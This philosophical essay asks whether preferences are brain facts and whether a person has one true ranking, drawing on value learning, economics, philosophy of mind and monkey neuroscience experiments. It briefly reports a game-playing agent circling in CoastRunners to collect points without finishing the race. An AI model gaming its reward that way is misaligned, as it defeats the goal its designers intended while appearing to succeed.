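# Whether human preferences are facts about brains, and whether a person or humanity has one true preference

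## What it would mean for a preference to be in the brain

A preference is a ranking of options or outcomes as better or worse for, or according to, someone. People often attribute preferences to one another, usually without trouble, as when they say that a friend prefers tea to coffee. Philosophers, economists and psychologists disagree about what makes such a statement true. It might be true because of something in the friend's brain, or because of what she does when offered both. Or perhaps attributing a preference to her is just a good way for other people to make sense of her.

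The disagreement began to matter in practice when computer scientists started designing AI systems that learn what people want. In *value learning*, a system infers this from evidence, such as people's choices or their answers to questions, so that nobody has to write the goal out in full. Designers who use this approach assume that there is a preference to learn, and usually that each person has only one. Researchers seldom examine these assumptions. In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) reviewed 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and found that most never define values and use "preferences" as a stand-in. They gathered the papers by following citations to four well-known works, three of which have human preferences or human feedback in their titles, so the sample probably favours papers about preferences. The lack of definitions is therefore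 more informative than the reliance on preferences.

### Ana and the cake

Ana resolves each morning not to eat cake, and each evening she eats it. What does she prefer?

Her doctor might reply that she prefers to go without and gives in to a craving each evening. The baker who sells her the cake could reply just as confidently that she prefers cake and isn't serious about her resolution. Someone else might say there is no single answer, since Ana ranks the options one way at eight in the morning and the other way at eight at night. All three could agree on every fact about what Ana says and does and still disagree about what she prefers.

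The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) distinguishes a *desire*, which has one object, from a preference, which is a subjective comparative evaluation in which an individual or a collective ranks X against Y. Ana can therefore desire cake and also desire an evening without it, just as an applicant can want both of two jobs. The puzzle is how she ranks the two evenings. She may rank the evening with cake higher on taste and lower on health. Philosophers call such rankings partial preferences, and they call a ranking that takes everything into account a total preference. The doctor and the baker are arguing about Ana's total preference.

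A *choice* is the act of selecting one of the available options. Choices are evidence about preferences, but inferring a preference from them requires describing the options correctly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Erna, a polite dinner guest who declines dessert when the fruit basket holds only an apple, but takes the apple when the basket also holds an orange. A sensible reading is that she minds taking the last piece of fruit, so she ranks outcomes more specific than "apple" and "no apple". An observer who used only those two descriptions would wrongly conclude that her preference had reversed, and watching more dinners would not correct the mistake.

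A *utility function* assigns higher numbers to preferred outcomes, so Ana prefers A to B exactly when u(A) > u(B). Only the order of the numbers matters unless further assumptions give the distances between them a meaning, so 2 and 1 work as well as 200 and 1. A ranking has such a function only if it is complete (for any two outcomes, she prefers one or ranks them equally) and transitive (if she prefers A to B and B to C, she prefers A to C). Ana's morning resolution implies u(no cake) > u(cake), but her evening preference implies u(cake) > u(no cake), and no function satisfies both. To describe her with a single utility function, one has to disregard the morning, disregard the evening, or redefine the outcomes, as in Erna's case.

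In machine learning, a *reward function* gives the numbers that an agent is modelled as trying to maximise, usually as a sum over many steps. In value learning, it stands for what the person wants. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) adds two terms. A *policy* is a complete description of what an agent does in every situation, and a *planner* turns what the person wants into what she does, errors included. With R for the reward function, p for the planner and π for the policy, the model is p(R) = π. Ana's policy is to resolve to go without cake and then eat it. The doctor explains this with a reward function that favours going without and a planner that fails at night. The baker explains it with a reward function that favours cake and a planner that gets her the cake every time. Both pairs yield the same π. Armstrong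 and Mindermann argue that choosing between them requires a *normative assumption* about what counts as a mistake or as a real want, and that observation cannot supply one.

Ana's morning resolution and her eating the cake that evening can even come from one unchanging set of numbers. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, model people who discount the future hyperbolically, which in the simplest version means dividing the value of an outcome by 1 plus its delay. With delay measured in days, such a person takes $100 now over $110 tomorrow, because 100 is more than 110/2, but prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30, because 110/32 is about 3.44 and 100/31 about 3.23. Suppose the cake is worth 10 to Ana, feeling well the next morning is worth 16, and delay is measured in half-days. In the morning, the cake is half a day away and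 counts for 10/2 = 5, while feeling well is a full day away and counts for 16/3, about 5.3, so she resolves to abstain. By evening the cake counts for 10 and feeling well for 16/2 = 8, so she eats the cake.

The arithmetic is consistent with two readings. Her preference may be 16 against 10, with the discounting a fault in her planner, or caring more about what is near may be part of what she wants. Evans and colleagues also worked backward from acts to preferences. They gave their model three episodes in which an agent ended up twice at a doughnut shop and once at a vegetarian café, and the model assigned a probability of 0.59 to a preference for the café. A model without time inconsistency inferred a preference for doughnuts from the same episodes.

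Reversals of this kind also occur outside food choices. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) describes an agent that prefers to buy a gym membership and then exercise, but prefers to go home once it has the membership. Only exponential discounting, which reduces value by a constant proportion for each unit of delay, rules out such reversals.

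### Why orders and habits fall short

Building a system that does what Ana tells it may not avoid these problems, because instructions can fail to capture what a person wants. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, pairs the story of King Midas, who got his wish that everything he touched turn to gold, with an agent that developers had trained to maximise its score in the racing game CoastRunners. The agent went round in circles collecting points and never finished the race. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *New report* (2015), which announced a paper on value learning by Nate Soares, warns that a superintelligent machine "will act as programmed", and that the program may fit human intentions poorly. Instructions can also conflict. If Ana tells a household assistant in the morning to keep cake out of the house and in the evening to order one, a rule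 of obedience doesn't settle which instruction it should follow. Developers do aim at more than obedience. Anthropic's published constitution for its Claude models, for example, explains "genuinely helpful" as benefiting the people the models deal with.

Habits are easy to record, and a system could learn them without asking Ana anything. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants (2024)* says that existing efforts often give users what their clicks suggest they want, but objects that a person may click on a link without benefiting from it or expressing her values. Gabriel also objects that people prefer things that harm them, out of ignorance or addiction, and that some of their preferences are malicious or concern other people's private lives. People who have had few opportunities may learn to want little, so satisfying their preferences entrenches the deprivation. Ordinary behaviour also gives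 little evidence about emergencies, when a good guess may matter most. Evans and colleagues mention someone who smokes every day, wishes to quit and regrets each cigarette. A model could predict his smoking accurately without capturing what he values.

So the designer looks past both orders and habits for what the person really wants. Many settle on an *idealised preference*, what someone would want with better information, reasoning or reflection, and some proposals would extrapolate the wishes of all humanity in the same way. Others question whether preferences are the right target. Gabriel points out that a rational and well-informed person can still want to hurt others, and he argues for fair principles that people with different moral beliefs could endorse. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) proposes aligning each system with standards suited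 to its role, such as the role of a good assistant. Neither proposal settles the question about Ana, because a good assistant still has to judge whether bringing her cake would please or undermine her.

*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2026), a paper on training AI with human feedback, starts from the premise that a person's reward function can't be observed, so anyone who wants to approximate it has to assume a model of how people express preferences. A good enough science of the brain might make that assumption unnecessary.

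### Four claims that are easy to confuse

Whether that hope is reasonable depends on what it means for a preference to be "in the brain". People use that phrase for three different claims, and often add a fourth, that each person has a single true preference.

1. The *dependence claim*: two people with identical brains would have identical preferences. If a machine copied Ana's brain down to the last molecule, the copy would rank cake exactly as Ana does.
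2. The *encoding claim*: some identifiable part or activity of the brain represents the preference. This would be true of Ana if the firing of one group of neurons rose and fell with the place of cake in her ranking.
3. The *recovery claim*: a full description of the brain is enough to work out the preference, or preferences if there are several, with no added assumption about which acts are errors. A scientist with such a description of Ana could conclude that she prefers to go without, and would not first have to decide that her evenings are lapses.
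4. The *uniqueness claim*: exactly one ranking is the person's true preference. Either the doctor or the baker could be right about Ana, for instance, but the two rankings could not be equally hers.

If a person's preference can be recovered from their brain, then it depends only on their brain. Recovery means that some method f correctly takes a full description B of any person's brain to that person's preference, f(B). Two people with identical brains have the same B, so f gives the same result for both, and since f is correct, they have the same preference. The argument requires one method for everyone, because a scientist who chose the method according to where each person lives would be using information from outside the brain.

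The converse fails, because dependence guarantees that some correct f exists but doesn't show which f it is. Suppose the doctor's rule is that a person prefers whatever she endorses on calm reflection, and the baker's is that she prefers whatever she is disposed to do. Suppose also that endorsement and disposition both depend on the brain alone. Then people with identical brains have identical preferences under either rule, so the dependence claim is true whichever rule is right. But the same complete description of Ana's brain implies that she prefers no cake under the doctor's rule and cake under the baker's. Similarly, two identical telegrams written with the same codebook carry the same message, but a clerk without the codebook cannot work out what it is.

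A defender of recovery may object that a full description includes the planner, so the scientist would see the craving override the plan. That is true, but to call the override an error, the scientist needs a standard for which process carries Ana's preference. The defender can add that Ana's opinions about her own lapses are in her brain too. But someone has to say why those opinions should outrank what she does in the evenings, and that again looks like a normative assumption.

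A preference could depend on the brain without being encoded in it, that is, without any part or activity of the brain representing it. The gap between rich and poor in a town likewise depends on its households, although no household contains the gap. A scientist might also find a signal that tracks Ana's appetite perfectly and still not know whether the appetite is her preference or something that overrides it. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* presents a view that could support an encoding claim. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes divides the brain into a learning subsystem and a mostly hardwired steering subsystem, which sets the goals and reward signals that shape the learning. If he is right, scientists could look in the steering subsystem for what trains Ana's wants, but they would need a further argument to show that it also represents how she ranks an evening with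 cake against one without. Encoding does not imply dependence either, because if a signal's history partly determines what it represents, the same signal in two identical brains could represent different things.

All three claims about the brain could be true while uniqueness is false. Suppose that Ana's preferences depend on her brain alone, that one pattern of activity represents a ranking with "no cake" on top and another represents a ranking with "cake" on top, and that a full description lets the scientist work out both without calling either a mistake. If nothing makes one ranking more truly Ana's than the other, she has no single true preference. Uniqueness could also be true on its own, if Ana had exactly one true ranking and it depended partly on things outside her head.

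### Where a preference might be

The simplest candidate for what a preference is is behaviour. On this view, Ana's preference is just a pattern in what she chooses or would choose. To learn it, an AI system would have to observe enough of her choices and extend the pattern to situations she has never faced. It would still need a rule for whether resolving to do something counts as a choice.

If Ana's preferences are in her brain, her behaviour is only evidence of them. The system would have to measure the relevant brain states or infer them from what she does, and either way its designers would have to know which states to look for.

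But Ana's preference may depend on her brain together with who is at the table and what sharing a cake means in her family. If so, the claim that preferences depend only on the brain is false, and a system with a perfect scan of her brain would lack some of the evidence about what she prefers. The system would also have to account for its own influence, because if it put cake in front of Ana, it would become part of the surroundings on which her preference depends.

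A preference could instead be part of an interpreter's model, the account an onlooker gives of Ana to explain and predict what she does. The doctor and the baker would then offer rival models, and a system would need standards for choosing between models that fit her behaviour equally well. Somebody would have to supply those standards, so this view fits badly with the recovery claim.

The last candidate is a group. Ana's household might decide to stop buying cake even though she and one of her children would each rather have it. A system that serves the household would have to find out whether the household has its own ranking, or produce one by *aggregation*, which means combining several people's preferences into one ranking or choice. The result of aggregation would depend partly on the rule the system's designers pick.

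## Four accounts of what a preference is

Franz leaves his office and buys a cappuccino at Starbucks. Dietrich and List (2016), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, explain the trip as most economists would. Franz prefers drinking coffee to going without, and he believes that Starbucks has coffee and his office has none. Economists write the preference as a utility function and the belief as a set of probabilities. They assume that Franz picks the act with the highest *expected utility*, which they calculate by multiplying the utility of each possible outcome by its probability and adding the results.

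Economists and philosophers disagree about what the utility function stands for. It could be shorthand for Franz's choices, or it could describe a real state of his mind. It could describe a disposition that something other than his mind could also produce. Or it could be part of the best interpretation someone else can give of him.

### Preferences as descriptions of choices

*Revealed preference* theory began with a 1938 paper by the economist Paul Samuelson. At the time, economists explained demand by consumers' preferences or utility, which many thought nobody could measure. Samuelson wanted to get the same results from purchases alone. He started by assuming that a shopper who buys basket A when she could afford a different basket B never buys B when she could afford A. This assumption is now known as the weak axiom of revealed preference.

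Suppose that apples and loaves cost €1 each, and a shopper buys 6 apples and 4 loaves for €10. She could have bought 4 apples and 6 loaves for the same money. The next week apples cost €2, and she buys 4 apples and 6 loaves for €14. Her old basket would now cost €16, more than she spends, so her choice is consistent with the axiom. If loaves had risen to €2 instead, her new basket would have cost €16 and her old one only €14, so buying the new basket would have violated the axiom.

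Hendrik Houthakker showed in 1950 that a stronger set of restrictions yields everything the older theory implied about demand, and Sydney Afriat showed in 1967 how to construct a utility function from a finite record of purchases (Beck, 2024, *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory*). Economists can therefore fit a utility function to observed choices and use it to predict others.

People can use these methods whatever they think preferences are. Beck argues against a stronger view, that a preference is only a pattern in choices. Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer defended a version of this view for economics in *The Case for Mindless Economics* (2008). As Dietrich and List reconstruct their argument, it starts from the premise that economists should test their theories only against choices. Gul and Pesendorfer add that an economic theory's content is whatever it implies about choices,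 so two theories that imply the same choices are the same theory. It follows that "Franz prefers coffee", as a statement of economics, means only that Franz chooses coffee in certain circumstances.

Dietrich and List reject both premises. The evidence available to a science grows as its instruments improve, and they see no reason for economists to ignore what people say or how their brains respond. They also point out that theories are usually about more than the evidence for them. For example, archaeologists use the pots they dig up as evidence for theories about the people who used them.

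### The drinker and the petrol

A man pours himself a glass of petrol from a bottle he thinks contains gin, and drinks it. The philosopher Bernard Williams used this case to ask what reasons the man has for acting. An observer who infers preferences directly from choices would record that the man prefers petrol to the water beside it. She might also predict that he will choose petrol from a labelled can tomorrow.

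Suppose he gives gin a utility of 10, water 4 and petrol −100, and let p be the probability he assigns to the bottle containing gin. Drinking from the bottle then has an expected utility of 10p − 100(1 − p), which exceeds 4 when p is above about 0.95. If he is 99 per cent sure, the expected utility is 8.9, so he drinks. A second man knows that the bottle holds petrol but gives petrol a utility of 5, so he drinks too. The observer sees the same act in both cases and can't tell which utilities led to it unless she knows what each man believes.

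More everyday cases have the same structure. Guala (2019), in *Preferences: Neither Behavioural nor Mental*, describes Tony, who prefers Pizza Vesuvio to Pizza Bella Napoli but thinks Vesuvio is closed, and Vincent, who simply prefers Bella Napoli. Both eat at Bella Napoli. Guala points out that the problem is circular, because an observer needs to know people's beliefs to infer their preferences from their choices, and their preferences to infer their beliefs. Samuelson avoided the circle by assuming that consumers know exactly what they are buying. Watching the drinker spit out the petrol would help, but Armstrong and Mindermann argue that even complete observation of behaviour does not determine what a person prefers.

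A defender of revealed preference can count beliefs among the circumstances of choice. Preferring gin to water then means choosing the gin when one believes that one glass holds gin and the other water. This gives the right answer about the drinker, but Guala objects that it brings back the psychology that behaviourists wanted to eliminate. The philosopher Johanna Thoma accepts beliefs but tries to avoid adding any other psychology. According to Beck, she proposes that economists describe each option in line with what the person believes about it, and include a feature whenever believing it present or absent would change a choice. They would then need no information about what motivates the person.

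Beck replies that the features that change a person's choices are the ones her preferences track, so Thoma is using information about preferences under another name. This seems too quick, because an economist could find those features by varying the options and observing what people choose, without assuming anything about motives. But Thoma has already accepted one kind of mental state, belief. If economists treat the drinker's belief about the bottle as something real behind his choice, it is hard to see why they shouldn't treat his liking for gin the same way.

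### Whether a pattern of choices can explain a choice

If preferring the vegetarian dish is just choosing it, then "she chose it because she preferred it" means she chose it because she chose it. Beck counts this and the problem about beliefs as the two main objections to revealed preference.

Vredenburgh (2023), in *Causal Explanation and Revealed Preferences*, treats a revealed preference as a behavioural disposition, a simple rule that leads to the same choice in the same type of situation. Her example is the economist Thomas Schelling's 1971 model of segregation, in which members of two groups live on a grid. Each resident has a threshold between 0 and 1 and stays put if at least that share of her neighbours belong to her own group. Otherwise, she moves to the nearest empty cell that meets her threshold. When the groups are about equal in size and everyone has the same threshold, a threshold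 below 1/3 produces a random pattern and one above 1/3 produces segregation.

Changing the threshold changes the outcome, so on a common view of causation the threshold is a cause. Vredenburgh argues that it can also explain the pattern better than psychology does. Some residents may be racist, and others may want a mixed neighbourhood in which at least 40 per cent of people are like them. If they all move under the same conditions, their different motives don't affect the pattern. She accepts that psychological states often better explain why one person made one choice.

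Beck criticizes her own 2020 paper and the idea that changing one choice can change another. Suppose a woman who prefers coffee to tea would also prefer a coin toss for coffee to a coin toss for tea. If somebody interfered with her first choice so that she took the tea, whatever produces her choices would be unaffected, and she would still pick the toss for coffee. Both choices have a common cause, and Beck thinks the preference is that cause.

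This is a good argument against identifying preferences with choices. It has less force against Schelling's thresholds, because a resident has her threshold even while she stays where she is. But Vredenburgh can use these thresholds only because she no longer treats a preference as the choices themselves. She says Guala inspired her defence, and her position is closer to his than to Samuelson's.

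### Preferences as real mental states

*Mentalism* is the view that preferences are real states of mind. Dietrich and List defend it by arguing that economists should treat preferences as physicists treat electrons. Physicists can't see an electron directly, but they can see the trail of droplets it leaves in a cloud chamber, and their best theory of the trail can't be true unless electrons exist.

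1. The best theories of economic decision-making can't be true unless something plays the role of a preference.
2. In any normal science, researchers should provisionally accept that whatever their best theories require in this way is real, unless they have independent reasons to doubt the theories.
3. Economics is a normal science.

Dietrich and List conclude that economists should provisionally accept preferences as real. To argue that preferences are also mental, they draw on *functionalism*, the view that what makes something a mental state is the role it plays. Beliefs represent the world to an agent, and preferences move the agent to act. They need only the weaker claim that playing such a role is a good sign that something is a mental state.

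Mentalists and their opponents also disagree about particular cases. Dietrich and List borrow one from the economist Amartya Sen, about a dinner guest much like Erna. At home he would take the largest apple, but as a guest he politely takes the medium one of three, or the small one if the largest has gone. Perhaps he too ranks outcomes more specific than apples, or perhaps he still wants the biggest apple and is following a rule of politeness. A host who wanted to please him would want to know which is right. Both explanations fit his choices at the table, so Gul and Pesendorfer would have to treat them as one theory. Dietrich and List say the two can have different implications for what the guest would report about himself and what he would do elsewhere.

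In *Functionalism and the Role of Psychology in Economics*, Clarke asks what mentalism implies about the brain. In his example, Eve has a utility of 100 for hearing an Aerosmith song and 80 for a Beyoncé song, and she thinks there is a 25 per cent chance that the top card of a deck is a diamond. A bet that gives her Beyoncé on a diamond and Aerosmith otherwise is worth 0.25 × 80 + 0.75 × 100 = 95, while the reverse bet is worth 85, so she takes the first. A functionalist adds that some physical variables in Eve, wherever they are and whatever they consist of, play the roles of the two utilities and the probability.

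Clarke argues that this leads to a dilemma. If functionalists put no limits on what counts as such a variable, their hypothesis is only a claim about which choices Eve would make in which situations. They could, for instance, define "Eve's utility for Aerosmith" as whatever overall condition of her brain makes her choose as she does, which would tell us nothing new. If they do set limits, they commit economists to risky claims about what happens in the brain and how Eve's dispositions would change.

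Dietrich and List could accept the risk, since any claim that something is real can turn out to be false. But the success of economic theory would then support mentalism less than their argument suggests. Eve's choices fit the theory whether or not her brain contains separate variables for Aerosmith, Beyoncé and the card, so mentalists would need evidence from psychology or neuroscience to show that it does.

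### Preferences as dispositions

Guala agrees that preferences are more than choices, but he denies that they have to be mental. He calls them dispositions that depend on beliefs. He says a system has a disposition if its causal properties make it behave in a certain way in certain circumstances. Solubility is an example, and people knew that salt dissolves in water long before they knew why. The petrol drinker has a disposition to drink what he believes to be gin, and he acts on it even when his belief is false.

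Tony once felt ill after eating pepperoni pizza, and he has refused it three times since. The first time, the pizza disgusted him. The second time, he felt no disgust but remembered the illness and decided against it. The third time, he refused out of habit, without thinking. Guala holds that Tony had the same preference each time, although a different mechanism produced each refusal. Philosophers call this *multiple realisability*, meaning that one kind of state can have different underlying mechanisms in different cases.

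Guala's case against mentalism relies on a more extreme example. A buyer is comparing cars X, Y and Z. She ranks them X, Y, Z for comfort, Z, X, Y for speed and Y, Z, X for price. To save effort, she compares the cars in pairs and prefers whichever ranks higher on more of the three criteria. X beats Y on comfort and speed, Y beats Z on comfort and price, and Z beats X on speed and price, so her preferences are circular. Now suppose the three members of a hiring committee rank the candidates Smith, Jones, Brown; Brown, Smith, Jones; and Jones, Brown, Smith. When they vote on the candidates in pairs, Smith beats Jones, Jones beats Brown and Brown beats Smith, each by two votes to one.

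The two patterns are formally the same, but the buyer's comes from a mental shortcut and the committee's from a voting rule. Breaking the committee's circle would require changing the rule, because better reasoning by its members wouldn't help. Economists apply the theory of choice to committees and households as well as to individuals, and biologists have found that hermit crabs tolerate electric shocks more readily in a good shell than in a poor one. If all of these have preferences, Guala argues, then preferences in general can't be psychological states. The cases share a disposition to choose.

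A mentalist may answer that committees also have mental states, in the functionalist sense. List and the philosopher Philip Pettit have argued that groups can be agents. Guala replies that no single science of the mind seems likely to explain the preferences of people, crabs and committees. He admits that the dispute is partly about what "mental" means.

For anyone trying to find out what a person really wants, a more serious objection is that the dispositional account counts too many behaviours as preferences. Guala does exclude behaviour that no change in costs would affect. His example is a cocaine habit, although he notes that even addicts' demand is rarely so rigid. By this test, Ana prefers the cake she eats each evening if a high enough price would make her stop. Her doctor could reply that people give in to temptation less often when it is expensive, but this doesn't show they prefer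 giving in.

### One preference, many brains

Multiple realisability explains how a preference could depend on the brain without being identical to any type of brain state. The amount of money in a purse depends on its contents, since two purses with exactly the same contents hold the same amount. But one purse can hold ten euros as a single note and another as ten one-euro coins, so holding ten euros can't be the same thing as containing a ten-euro note.

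Brains could be related to preferences in the same way. Suppose Tony was in brain state N₁ when he first refused the pizza and N₂ when he later refused it out of habit. If his preference were identical to the type N₁, he would no longer have had it in N₂. Yet it could still be true that anyone whose brain was exactly like Tony's on either occasion would have exactly the preferences he had then. A complete brain state may determine what a person prefers, even though people can have the same preference in many different brain states.

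Dietrich and List use this point to distinguish mentalism from the hope that neuroscience will replace psychology. They describe a cat that appears in the kitchen while its owner is preparing food. Anyone can explain this by saying that the cat wants to eat and believes there is food in the kitchen. They can also predict that the cat will go to the living room if the smell of food starts coming from there. Making the same prediction from the cat's neurons would require starting again with a vast amount of detail.

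A defender of identity could say that the preference is the state of being in N₁ or N₂ or any other state on a long list. But if the states have nothing in common except the preference, the list won't help a scientist recognise the next case. She could also restrict the claim to human beings, or to one person at one time. Multiple realisability can't rule out this narrower claim without evidence, because, as Guala says, how much the mechanisms vary is an empirical question. Neuroscientists who look for a common value signal are in effect assuming that human brains vary less than Tony's story suggests.

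### Preferences as the best interpretation

Donald Davidson took up the circle of belief and preference in its most general form. In *Radical Interpretation* (1973), he imagined someone trying to understand a speaker of an unknown language. The interpreter can't work out what the speaker means without knowing what he believes, or what he believes without knowing what he means. Davidson later added preferences to the puzzle. His solution was the *principle of charity*, under which the interpreter assumes that the speaker is mostly right about the world and mostly coherent, and chooses the reading that best fits this assumption. She would therefore conclude that the petrol drinker likes gin and is mistaken about what is in the bottle, because a taste for petrol wouldn't fit the rest of his life.

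*Interpretivism* adds to this method a claim about what preferences are. Its defenders hold that the evidence about a person's attitudes is what he does and says, and in what circumstances. They argue that this evidence singles out a set of beliefs and preferences only if the interpreter assumes that the person is largely rational, and that no further fact could make a fully informed, charitable interpreter wrong. If they are right, having a preference is simply being someone to whom such an interpreter would attribute it. Daniel Dennett reached a similar view in *The Intentional Stance* (1987). Taking that stance means treating something as a rational agent and predicting that it will do what its beliefs and desires give it reason to do. For Dennett, anything whose behaviour we can reliably predict in this way really has beliefs and desires.

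Most critics dispute the last premise. Dietrich and List, who use both charity and Dennett's stance in defending mentalism, think it is a fallacy to conclude that something doesn't exist because nobody can observe it. A person may have a preference that even the best interpreter would miss. Interpretivists can reply that this hidden preference would make no difference to anything the person did or said, and that it is unclear what would make it the person's own.

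Another worry is that two interpretations might be equally good. Davidson expected some of this and compared it to measuring temperature in Celsius or Fahrenheit, where the numbers differ but the facts don't. The comparison works badly for Ana, because a friend who wanted to help her would act differently depending on whether he accepted the doctor's reading or the baker's. Each reading makes her rational in one respect and foolish in another, so neither is clearly better by the principle of charity.

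### What each account implies about the brain

The accounts differ over whether preferences depend on the brain alone (dependence), whether something in the brain represents them (encoding), whether a scientist could work them out from a full description of the brain (recovery), and whether each person has exactly one true ranking (uniqueness).

| Account | Dependence | Encoding | Recovery | Uniqueness |
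|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revealed preference | Yes, if hypothetical choices count | Not needed | Yes, if hypothetical choices count | Only if choices are consistent |
| Mentalism | Yes | Open | Open | Open |
| Dispositional account | For individuals, usually | Not needed | Open | Open |
| Interpretivism | No | Not needed | No | Not guaranteed |

Revealed preference fits the recovery claim best, provided a preference is what someone would choose and not just what they have chosen. A full description of the brain would then in principle be enough to work out the preference, leaving aside the rest of the body. If only actual choices counted, two people with identical brains could have different preferences just because shops had offered them different things. The scientist also wouldn't have to decide which choices were errors, because under revealed preference nobody can choose against their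 own preferences. But this account implies that the petrol drinker prefers petrol, unless the scientist also works out what he believes.

Mentalists have a weaker case. Dietrich and List treat a person's mental states as a function of brain states, so on their view preferences depend on the brain. They also need something in the person to play the role of a preference, but it could be spread across the brain and differ between people, and it need not represent a ranking. In recovering the polite guest's preferences, they reject the explanation that he is irrational because it would be uncharitable, which is an assumption about what counts as an error. Even if preferences are real, a person may have more than one ranking.

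On the dispositional account, an individual's preferences usually depend on the brain, but Vredenburgh describes exceptions. She borrows an example from the AI pioneer Herbert Simon, of an ant whose crooked path across a beach reflects the shape of the beach more than anything in the ant. Where scientists can't separate what an agent contributes from what its surroundings contribute, she places the preference at the boundary between them. Tony's three refusals show why no single part of the brain has to encode a preference. A scientist trying to recover a preference would also have to separate it from the beliefs that trigger it. Someone whose preferences are circular, like the car buyer, has no ranking of those options, and so no single true ranking.

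Of the four accounts, interpretivism departs furthest from the idea that each person has one true set of preferences located in the brain. Davidson imagined lightning striking a swamp and producing an exact physical copy of him. He denied that the copy would have any thoughts, because it would have no history with the things it seemed to think about. Dennett argued that an aim need not be encoded to be attributed. His example was a chess program that, according to a rival programmer, thought it should get its queen out early, although nothing in its code stated that aim. Different interpretations can also fit a person equally well, so the person may have no single true ranking. The principle of charity is itself a normative assumption of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann describe, so an interpreter would have to supply it even with a perfect scan of Ana's brain.

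## Whether the brain contains a value signal

Neuroeconomists study how brains make choices, and many of them take the utility function literally. They think that when Franz chooses coffee, neurons in his brain first represent how much each option is worth to him, and his brain then compares these values. The idea of subjective value goes back to Daniel Bernoulli, who in 1738 discussed a game in which a player tosses a coin until it lands heads and wins $1 if that happens on the first toss, $2 on the second, $4 on the third and so on. Each possible ending adds 50 cents to the expected winnings, and there are infinitely many possible endings, so the expected winnings are infinite. Yet few people would pay even $10 to play. Bernoulli proposed that an extra dollar is worth less to people the more money they have. If the value of money to the player grows with the logarithm of the amount, and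 we ignore the player's other money, the game is worth the same as a certain $2.

Economists usually treat such numbers as a convenient description. Milton Friedman compared people making choices to a billiards player who makes excellent shots as if he knew geometry. If neuroeconomists are right that the numbers are also in the brain, the encoding claim is true in a strong form, and a scientist could in principle find the neurons that represent how much Ana values an evening with cake.

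### Monkeys choosing juice

The best-known evidence comes from Padoa-Schioppa and Assad (2006), in *Neurons in Orbitofrontal Cortex Encode Economic Value*. They recorded 931 neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex, a part of the frontal lobe just above the eyes, while two monkeys chose between two juices in varying amounts. The monkeys' choices gave an exchange rate between the juices. If a monkey split its choices evenly between one drop of grape juice and three drops of apple juice, then a drop of grape was worth three drops of apple to it.

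Some neurons tracked the value of one of the juices on offer, others tracked the value of the juice the monkey chose, and a third group tracked which juice it chose. A neuron that tracked chosen value would respond about equally to one drop of grape and three of apple, although the taste and volume differed. The responses also stayed the same when the juices swapped sides on the screen, so the neurons weren't just signalling where the monkey was about to look. A follow-up paper, *The representation of economic value in the orbitofrontal cortex is invariant* (Padoa-Schioppa and Assad, 2007), reported that a neuron's response to one juice typically didn't depend on which other juice was available.

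Recordings can't show that value-tracking neurons help produce a choice. Padoa-Schioppa and Cai (2011), in *Orbitofrontal Cortex and the Computation of Subjective Value*, thought that studies of brain damage had already shown that they do. But brain damage usually destroys these neurons along with everything around them, so it shows at most that choices depend on the damaged region. Padoa-Schioppa's laboratory later described the evidence as still correlational and set out to change the neurons' activity directly.

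Ballesta, Shi and colleagues (2020), in *Values Encoded in Orbitofrontal Cortex Are Causal to Economic Choices*, passed electric currents through the orbitofrontal cortex of three monkeys. In one experiment, two of the monkeys saw offers of two juices, A and B, one after the other for half a second each, and then chose. The researchers ran 194 sessions of about 400 trials, including 50 control sessions without current. They modelled the probability of choosing B as Φ(a₀ + a₁ log(q_B/q_A)), plus a term for the order of the offers, where q_A and q_B are the amounts on offer and Φ is the S-shaped cumulative normal curve. Leaving order aside, the monkey is indifferent when the expression in brackets is zero, so one unit of A is worth exp(−a₀/a₁) units of B. The steepness a₁ measures how consistently the monkey chooses around that point.

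Applying a current of at least 100 microamps while the first juice was on the screen shifted the monkeys' choices towards the second (29 sessions, p = 0.0000088). Applying it during the second offer shifted their choices towards the first (25 sessions, p = 0.0003) and made them less consistent (p = 0.0025). The exchange rate between the juices didn't change systematically, and a current of 25 microamps had none of these effects at a detectable level. The strong current seems to have interfered with the monkeys' valuation of whichever juice they were looking at.

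The other experiment tested whether a weaker current could raise values. Neurons for the two juices are intermixed, so an electrode can't stimulate only one kind. But these neurons adapt to the range of values on offer, so their firing rates cover the same span whether that range is wide or narrow. Suppose that span is 10 spikes per second, offers of juice A are worth between 0 and 6, and offers of juice B between 0 and 3. If the current adds one spike per second to both groups of neurons, that tenth of the span is equivalent to an extra 0.6 in value for A and 0.3 for B. The monkey should then choose A more often.

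Two monkeys made choices in 97 sessions, with a current of 50 microamps in about half the trials. As the researchers predicted, the current shifted choices towards the juice with the wider range. The shift in the exchange rate correlated with the difference in ranges (r at least 0.34, p ≤ 0.0007). A correlation of 0.34 accounts for only about 12 per cent of the variation between sessions. Differences in how well the current worked would have weakened the correlation, but the result is still far from fine control over what the animals chose.

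In the journal's *Peer Review File* (2020), one referee worried that the monkeys might have been too confused to evaluate either juice and had defaulted to the one they chose more often. Ballesta and colleagues checked 31 sessions in which the monkeys had chosen the two juices about equally often, and found a higher correlation, of 0.45 or more. This is good evidence against the referee's explanation. Another referee suspected that the strong current had also activated fibres running past the area to other regions. The researchers couldn't rule this out, but noted that silencing neurons in mice without affecting passing fibres had also made choices less consistent.

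They later avoided most of the problem by using only 5 to 15 microamps. *Orbitofrontal cortex contributes to the comparison of values underlying economic choices* (Ballesta, Shi and Padoa-Schioppa, 2022) reports 91 sessions with two monkeys. Current during the second offer, when the monkeys could first compare the juices, made their choices less consistent (p = 0.0011) but didn't change the exchange rate between the juices. In one session the steepness of the choice curve, which measures consistency, fell from 8.49 to 5.78, while a unit of the preferred juice stayed worth about 2.1 units of the other. Current during the first offer didn't have this effect on consistency. The researchers concluded that the orbitofrontal cortex helps to compare values, but they couldn't exclude a role for other areas.

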